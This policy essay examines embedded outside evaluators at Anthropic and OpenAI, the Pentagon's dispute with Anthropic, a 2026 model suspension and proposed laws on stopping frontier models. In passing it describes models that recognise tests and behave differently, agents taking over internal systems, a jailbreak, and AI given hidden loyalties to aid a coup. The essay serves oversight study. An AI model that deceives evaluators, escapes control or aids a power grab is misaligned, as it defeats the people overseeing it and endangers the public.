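Neither the American order nor a typical British test puts an outsider inside a lab while it trains a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that meaningful testing requires an outsider inside the lab, because many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An outside tester who only has access to the model can't see whether the company's monitoring covers every agent or how staff respond to an alert.

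Anthropic committed in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It hopes evaluators who see the secret material can give the public trustworthy conclusions.

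The table shows the arrangements that the two labs had announced by early December 2026.

| Lab | Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with employee-like access |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Biological and chemical risks in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Capabilities, resistance to attack and behaviour of models | Anthropic pays for the work |
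| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and its monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Six-week pilot on site |
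| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest to the original promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes its terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

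Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. The company is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Faculty's connection to Accenture raises a different problem. A group of evaluators has argued that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

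OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed its agreements in November. Depending on the task, its assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. That is much more than a pre-release tester normally gets, but critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think it falls far short of what Altman promised.

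They object most to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons that include protecting intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

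OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the access over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The restriction still matters, because a company can't list the right people if it doesn't know who has the information. In July, the leaders who dealt with the agents' takeover of an internal system didn't know what another team had seen in May.

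Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. His conclusion seems fair, though Apollo's four months run into 2027, and its reports will be better evidence than the contract.

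A METR study of Anthropic from November is the best example so far of what deep access can reveal. It began before the September commitment and was separate from it. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the measured increase in benchmark progress as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

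### What good access can still miss

Anthropic's most capable models in that study were internal ones that the public couldn't use. The company had finished training three of them between July and October. Employees who used the most capable one estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People are often poor judges of their own productivity, so the figure may be much too high, but the models were clearly doing important work. A government that examined models only after their public release would have examined these late or not at all.

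One remedy is to examine the company at regular intervals, whatever its release plans. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an early example. It drew on the labs' most capable internal models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. OpenAI's June proposal similarly calls for outside assessments of internal use, but by government-certified organisations.

Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. UK AISI considers this the main limitation of its September results, because GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently after detecting signs of a simulation. Such signs might make a model behave better, as if someone were watching, or worse, as if nothing were real. Evaluators with access to training records and internal use can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work, which testers outside the company can't do.

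Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs. The chance that 100 test runs show nothing wrong is 0.999^100, or about 90%. If customers run the model 100,000 times, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times. Testers can search for known problems more efficiently by recreating earlier incidents, as UK AISI did in September. The institute admits that finding new kinds of failure is an unsolved technical problem.

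Evaluators may also get more material than they can read. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had so many records that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An overseer with unlimited access but few employees would have the same problem.

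The public also can't check conclusions that rest on secret evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. They could share their main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions in general terms. They also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

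Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The concern is reasonable, but it also suits a company that wants to protect its lead. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reading of the evidence without making that evidence public. The public would still have to trust the evaluators, but would no longer depend on one team's judgement.

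Every additional person with access can also leak something, by accident or on purpose. An evaluator might take a job with a rival, or a foreign spy might find a small nonprofit easier to break into than a lab. OpenAI's programme includes a secure environment on its own premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Testing can cause accidents too. The recent incidents that UK AISI cites in its September post include one from its own incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing.

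Some of these protections make testing less independent. If the model stays on the lab's computers, the weights are harder to steal, but the lab may be able to see the testers' questions and train its next model to do well on them. The government also can't safely send classified questions to a company's ordinary servers. It could instead test the model on classified computers, and OpenAI's June proposal would give the federal testing centre access to such machines. But this could mean copying the weights onto them, and the government would then have to guard that copy as carefully as the lab guards its own.

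## When a government has too much say over a lab

An overseer that can inspect a lab and delay its releases has leverage over it. Critics of this leverage often accept that AI models can be dangerous, but they fear that officials will use their new powers for purposes other than safety.

1. Oversight lets officials delay or refuse things that a lab wants.
2. Officials can trade that power for concessions that have nothing to do with safety.
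3. Labs depend on the state for chips, permits and contracts, so they can't easily resist.
4. A government that commands the most capable AI needs fewer people's cooperation, which weakens an old check on its power.

If all of this is right, a law meant to protect people from AI models could leave them less protected from their own government.

Oversight is partly meant to let officials delay a lab, and the power to delay a launch gives them a lot of leverage. If a new model would earn a lab $10 billion a year, each day of delay costs the lab about $27 million, and a month costs more than $800 million.

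Officials have used such leverage in broadcasting. The R Street Institute cites Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' remarks about Trump. A broadcaster can't operate without its licence, so the threat can work even if the commission never carries it out. An AI overseer that took orders from the White House could threaten to delay a lab's launch in the same way.

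Labs also depend on the state for chips, power, permits, government contracts and access to foreign markets, according to the Cairo Review. But a company can depend on the state and still refuse its demands. When the Pentagon demanded fewer restrictions on military use in 2026, Anthropic refused, while OpenAI and xAI gave in, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Anthropic is still in business, though it says its refusal has cost it billions of dollars.

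### Power that needs fewer people

Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, stall or talk to journalists. In August 1991, commanders of elite Soviet units balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI more capable than people could remove this check, even in established democracies. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could give its systems a hidden loyalty that passes security tests and takes effect after the army has deployed them. Or a few officials or executives could keep the strongest AI abilities in hacking, strategy and weapons design to themselves, and use them to gain enough power to seize control.

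Surveillance is a simpler example. Suppose one analyst can follow the messages of 50 people. Watching a million people would take 20,000 analysts, any of whom might object or leak. If a model reads the messages and 100 people run it, the government needs only 100 willing people.

This part of the argument is a forecast. Nobody has staged a coup this way, and current models are too unreliable to run an army. The same reasoning counts against anyone having exclusive control of powerful AI, including a lab's chief executive. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves want governments to increase their oversight of frontier AI projects. They also want principles for the government's own use of AI, and several independent suppliers for critical systems.

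The power to stop a release doesn't by itself give a government control of a model. The danger grows if officials use that power to gain control, for instance by delaying a launch until the lab hands over a version that never refuses a request.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to allow two military uses of Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

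American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The terms for the department's use of Claude were looser than those for commercial customers and allowed offensive cyber operations. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement.

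In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

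The Pentagon had serious arguments too. It held that an elected government, not a contractor, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools, and that existing laws and military policies already covered Anthropic's two concerns. Commanders also need to know that their software will work. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary on a conservative site, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence.

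Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. That could be unworkable during an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects more broadly to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the Pentagon in this case.

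The department also worried that Anthropic could secretly alter or disable the model. Nobody can fully inspect a model's weights for hidden restrictions, so a buyer has to trust the developer to some extent. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. Anthropic also gave unrebutted evidence that it can't change or switch off a model once the military has installed it.

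On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the two limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

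Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Agencies not involved in the dispute complied at once, including the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

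Anthropic received the department's formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it received the determination behind the notice on 19 March, ten days after going to court.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two supply-chain laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. Officials had rarely used either law, and Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use, in September 2025.

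Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, which complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond first. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

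The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges questioned at a May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

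Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the designation on 25 September. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and permitted by contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but found them legally irrelevant.

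Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report carried by Formosa Deportiva.

The table compares the rulings. The details of how the Washington majority read the law and treated the missing procedure come from The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which drew on Anthropic's later petition.

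| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed for the military in 2010 | Section 4713, from a 2018 law on federal purchasing |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Retaliation for speech | The government retaliated | Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms led to its exclusion |
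| Missing procedure | Unlawful, and it mattered | Harmless, because it would not have changed the decision |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation | The court upheld the designation, 2–1 |

In practice, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic are no longer in force. The California ruling left the Washington designation in place, so Michael could say afterwards that Anthropic was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported.

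Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach any government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November because it saw no broadly significant legal question for the full court to settle (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

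### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everybody because it couldn't check users' nationalities in real time.

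The Commerce Department's order was an export control, a restriction on giving sensitive technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of such controls on frontier AI. According to the website Noqta, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote a letter to Amodei. Noqta dates the letter 1 June, which is doubtful because Anthropic didn't launch the models until eight days later.

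Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side. The order to suspend access cited national security but no specific concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The government had described the evidence to the company only verbally. The jailbreak essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order and found that other companies' models could do the same things.

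Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small, and the government may have known more than it told the company. The Cairo Review says officials may have had classified information about Chinese access to Mythos, but doubts that this was the main reason. Even so, American and British government testers had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. No tester had found a way to broadly unlock its hacking abilities, though Anthropic had warned that somebody probably would.

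The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The models had been off for 19 days. The end of the suspension doesn't show whether officials had been right to worry, since they might have received better safeguards or realised that the danger was smaller than they had thought.

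### Direction, intervention and coercion

A government may tell a lab what to do for three different reasons. It may be a customer, in which case it can legitimately direct the work it pays for and go to another supplier if the lab refuses its terms. It may be protecting other people from a dangerous model or from the lab's conduct, in which case officials should have evidence of the danger, treat similar models alike and lift the restriction once the danger has passed. Or it may be coercing the lab, either by using a power granted for one purpose to extract something unrelated or by punishing the lab for refusing or speaking out.

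When a lab says no, a customer takes its money elsewhere, while an official who wants to coerce the lab targets the rest of its business. The table applies these distinctions to the government's main actions.

| Action | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for "all lawful uses" in a contract | Direction | Anthropic could refuse and lose the contract |
| Removing Claude from military systems | Direction | A buyer can change suppliers |
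| Stopping contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work | Disputed | It could protect military systems or punish a refusal |
| Banning contractors from all other business with Anthropic | Coercion | That business had no connection to military systems |
| Threatening to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits | Coercion | Hegseth wouldn't accept a refusal |
| Suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Safety intervention, poorly justified | Officials claimed a danger but gave little evidence |

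The disputed case is hard to decide. A department that distrusts a piece of software can reasonably keep it out of its weapons, including the parts that contractors build. But Hegseth also ordered Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger. If he only wanted to avoid Claude's limits, he could have ended the contract without declaring the company a security risk.

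Congress passed the Defense Production Act so that presidents could make companies accept defence work, and some would defend the threat to compel Anthropic on that ground. Compulsion might be justified in a real emergency with no alternative supplier, but Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, which weakens that defence.

The June suspension is harder to classify. It came less than three months after Lin first ruled for Anthropic, so some people will suspect revenge. But there is no public evidence that officials demanded anything in return for lifting it, and other parts of the government were working with Anthropic on its Mythos models at the time. It looks more like a safety intervention that officials carried out badly. An order aimed at foreigners shut out American customers too, and officials gave Anthropic no written account of the danger to respond to.

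Early access for intelligence agencies can combine direction with safety work. The Cairo Review mentions reports from early June that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for later attacks. If the NSA was a customer and Anthropic supplied the model willingly, this was ordinary direction, whether or not the operation was justified. Anthropic had offered government agencies access to Mythos, and its terms for defence customers already allowed offensive cyber operations.

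Under the June 2026 executive order, though, the NSA's director also decides which models are capable enough for the government's early-access route. This makes the NSA both a safety tester and a spy agency, and the two jobs can conflict. If a model can break into a widely used program, a safety tester would want the program's maker to fix the flaw, but a spy might prefer to keep it secret and use it. If labs don't dare refuse early access, the agency could use safety reviews to get new hacking tools before anyone else has them. The reports about Mythos don't show that this has happened, but an overseer outside the intelligence agencies would be less tempted to do it.

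### Would a law narrow officials' discretion?

Supporters of oversight can reply that both episodes happened without an oversight statute, and that officials improvised with purchasing and export laws. Continuing oversight would limit officials to listed powers, and courts could enforce those limits. In its June statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe models if the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a draft bill the company later circulated would bar any department other than Commerce from suspending a model and require Commerce to ask a judge.

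The two court cases had nearly the same facts but different outcomes, which is good evidence that the wording of a law matters. The law that Lin applied describes sabotage by an adversary and requires officials to explain why milder measures wouldn't work, and she found that the Pentagon had failed on both counts. The law in the Washington case is worded more broadly, and the Pentagon won. The majority in that case said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

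The comparison is imperfect because different judges decided the cases and disagreed about whether officials had retaliated. A more deferential court might have upheld both designations. Limits also depend on how quickly courts act. Lin issued her first order 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the Washington court took 200 days to decide, despite an accelerated schedule. The June suspension lasted 19 days, so even a court as quick as Lin's might have helped only near the end.

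Critics can answer that officials tend to use a power more widely once it is written down. In a contract dispute with Anthropic, an American company, Hegseth used a law that Anthropic says Congress aimed at hostile foreigners. Use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 mobilisation law, has also widened. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make AI developers share safety-test results, and less than three years later Hegseth threatened to use it to remove a lab's safety limits. Broadcasting law is another example, because Carr defends his threats as serving "the public interest", a phrase that can cover almost anything.

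These examples support the critics, but they all involve broad laws. Lin's ruling shows a narrower law restraining officials who tried to apply it too broadly. The examples are also selective, since the news rarely covers powers that officials use only as intended.

Critics make a stronger point when they say that a new law doesn't remove the old ones. If Congress created an AI overseer with limited powers and left other laws unchanged, officials who disliked those limits could still use export controls or purchasing rules. The new law would have to bar officials from suspending a model except under its terms, and judges would have to enforce that even when the government cited national security. The April decision in Washington suggests that some judges would hesitate, especially during a war.

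A law on suspending models also wouldn't settle the Pentagon dispute, which was about what the government may do with a model it already has. Congress could put firm limits on the overseer and still leave the military free to use AI for any surveillance that current law allows. If the worry is that a government will need fewer people's cooperation, Congress would have to limit surveillance and autonomous weapons directly, whichever company supplies the model.

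## Who may stop a model, on what grounds and with what appeal

How well a law restrains officials depends on how it words their powers. The power that matters most to a lab is the stop power, which is legal authority to delay, restrict or halt a model's training, internal use or release. A stop power has five parts.

1. Who gives the order: an official, a judge or the legislature itself.
2. The stage at which the order can apply, from training to withdrawal after release.
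3. The standard of risk, meaning how large and how likely the harm must be.
4. How long the order lasts, and what officials must do to renew it.
5. Who reviews the order, and how soon.

A weakness in one safeguard can make the others ineffective. A strict standard of risk does little to protect a lab if no judge can review the order for two months, and a short time limit does little if officials can renew the order on the same evidence.

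Stopping a model is only one part of controlling it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a person controls a system only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse what happened, and if they stand to lose something by failing to act. METR's staff inside Anthropic can detect problems and challenge decisions, but they can't stop a model. The Commerce Department could stop Anthropic's models in June, but the public has little evidence of how well it could detect a danger. Nobody can reverse the publication of a model's weights, so control over that decision has to come before publication.

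Rosenbacke and colleagues would have an outside supervisor start with a question, then issue a warning, and finally an order. The orders would cover a short published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting agents work outside a sandbox. Officials also have to be willing to use their strongest power. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

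### The main designs

Three bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would each give the leading role to a different federal body. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, relies on the Secretary of Commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, relies on the Department of Homeland Security. The American AI Security Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, relies on the National Security Agency (NSA). Anthropic and OpenAI have each proposed their own plans. Of the six designs, only the European Union's AI Act is in force.

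| Design | Who can order a stop | Stages it reaches | Standard of risk | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Development, internal use and release | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Hearing inside the department; a court after a final order |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Release and use | Much the same | – | A judge decides from the start |
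| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | Testing before release | – | A legal deadline for the test | No order to review |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Systems offered to others | A serious incident outside testing | – | – |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, through its recommendations | Before release or after a major change | Serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities | 30 days, extendable by 30 | – |
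| EU AI Act | European Commission | Models on the EU market | Where "necessary and appropriate" | None fixed | EU courts |

A dash marks a point that public accounts of a design leave open.

### The FRONTIER Act in detail

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed stop power of the American proposals. It would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must do one of three things: help someone make or release a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material". This wording, which Illinois's bill shares, is vague enough that one Secretary might act on a 1% chance of harm and another might wait for 30%.

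An order would normally go through these steps.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The lab first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger is too close.
2. The lab has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary, or an officer whom the Secretary picks, must decide within 30 days of the request, and the department has to show adequate evidence for the order.
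3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary can't issue another one on the same facts.
4. To go on, the Secretary needs a final order with a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding on the facts at that time.
5. The lab can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

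Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the lab meets them or the danger has passed. An order can restrict only certain users, or only versions of the model that lack a particular safeguard. It would normally extend to later models that the lab trains on the halted model's outputs, so the lab couldn't evade it by copying the model's abilities into a new one.

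Step 1 leaves a gap because no court may review a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A Secretary could therefore halt a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without a judge ever ruling on whether the evidence justified it. The department doesn't have to publish provisional orders, though Congress would get a copy within three days.

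Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises the bill from the other side, because it lets the lab make the initial decision to release a dangerous model. Under the bill, a lab has reduced its risks enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. Labs have a strong incentive to conclude that the benefits outweigh the risk, since they receive much of the benefit as revenue while most of the risk falls on other people.

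Labs with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would not make that judgement alone. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, which could see unredacted records at any time. If the assessor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. A smaller lab that trained a dangerous model could still receive a stop order, but the Secretary would have to learn of the danger some other way.

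### A judge before the halt

Anthropic's draft uses almost the same threshold of harm but requires the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it can stop a model. According to CNA, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would examine the labs periodically and report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The labs could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

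Having to convince a judge would discourage officials from acting on a hunch or a grudge, but it takes time, and the judge may know nothing about AI. In an emergency, federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side. But officials would need to have their evidence ready, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did much of their work there within 13 hours.

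Anthropic has an interest in limiting a power that officials could use against it, and the draft came four months after the June suspension. These are reasons to examine closely the parts of the draft that would help every lab, such as the high standard of harm, though they don't make involving a judge a bad idea.

### Testing, shutdown and review before release

OpenAI's blueprint would make government testing compulsory but give the government no power to block a release. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the plan by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, mainly objects that the requirement is only as strong as the testing centre's capacity. If the centre can't keep up with every frontier release, labs can let the deadline pass and release their models. Even a fully staffed centre could only delay a release until it finished the test.

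OpenAI proposes one form of commercial pressure, under which federal agencies would stop using frontier models that hadn't gone through a recognised safety evaluation. That could matter to a lab with large government contracts, but much less to one that sells mainly to consumers.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop a model's operations, cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down completely (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill following OpenAI*). This requirement is sensible under any of the designs, because an order to stop is useless if the lab can't carry it out. It can't work for models with published weights, which run on other people's computers.

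A House bill would let Homeland Security order a slowdown as well as a shutdown, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and that the department would have to consult Commerce and intelligence officials before giving an order.

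Of the three bills, the American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring a licence. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, though it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances for this work. But his bill would give a spy agency influence over every covered release, and that agency would have a conflict of interest when it learned of a security flaw it could exploit.

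A lab that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and up to $20 million a day under the Kill Switch Act. A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, so a lab could pay either fine and still come out ahead. The FRONTIER Act also provides for up to 10 years in prison for a person who wilfully breaks an order, which would probably deter executives more than a fine.

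### When Congress gives the order itself

Some legislators do not want to leave the decision to an official. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress set up an agency to protect the public. The pause would apply to every lab, so no official could favour one of them.

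It is difficult to define which models the ban should cover. Crowell & Moring lists some of the bill's criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep running when a person tries to shut the model down. Current models already speed up AI research to some degree, and in UK AISI's tests they broke into secured systems in a simulated network. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban would cover models that millions of people use, but if a model had to meet them all, the ban might take effect only after someone had built what it was meant to prevent.

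Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a related bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Other proposals would help officials detect problems but would not let them stop a model. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would make developers report incidents such as the loss of control over an agent, and Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead the testing of models. The reports and test results could supply evidence for a stop order if another body had the power to issue one.

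### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can gather information, evaluate models and, under Article 93, request that a provider reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

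The Commission may begin with what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. A provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

The European standard is much looser than the FRONTIER Act's. The Commission doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is imminent, and its measures have no fixed end date. It would probably act more slowly, though, because it would normally gather information and talk to the provider before restricting anything. Its orders cover only the European market, so a lab could withdraw a model there and keep selling it in the United States.

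### Would these designs have changed the June suspension?

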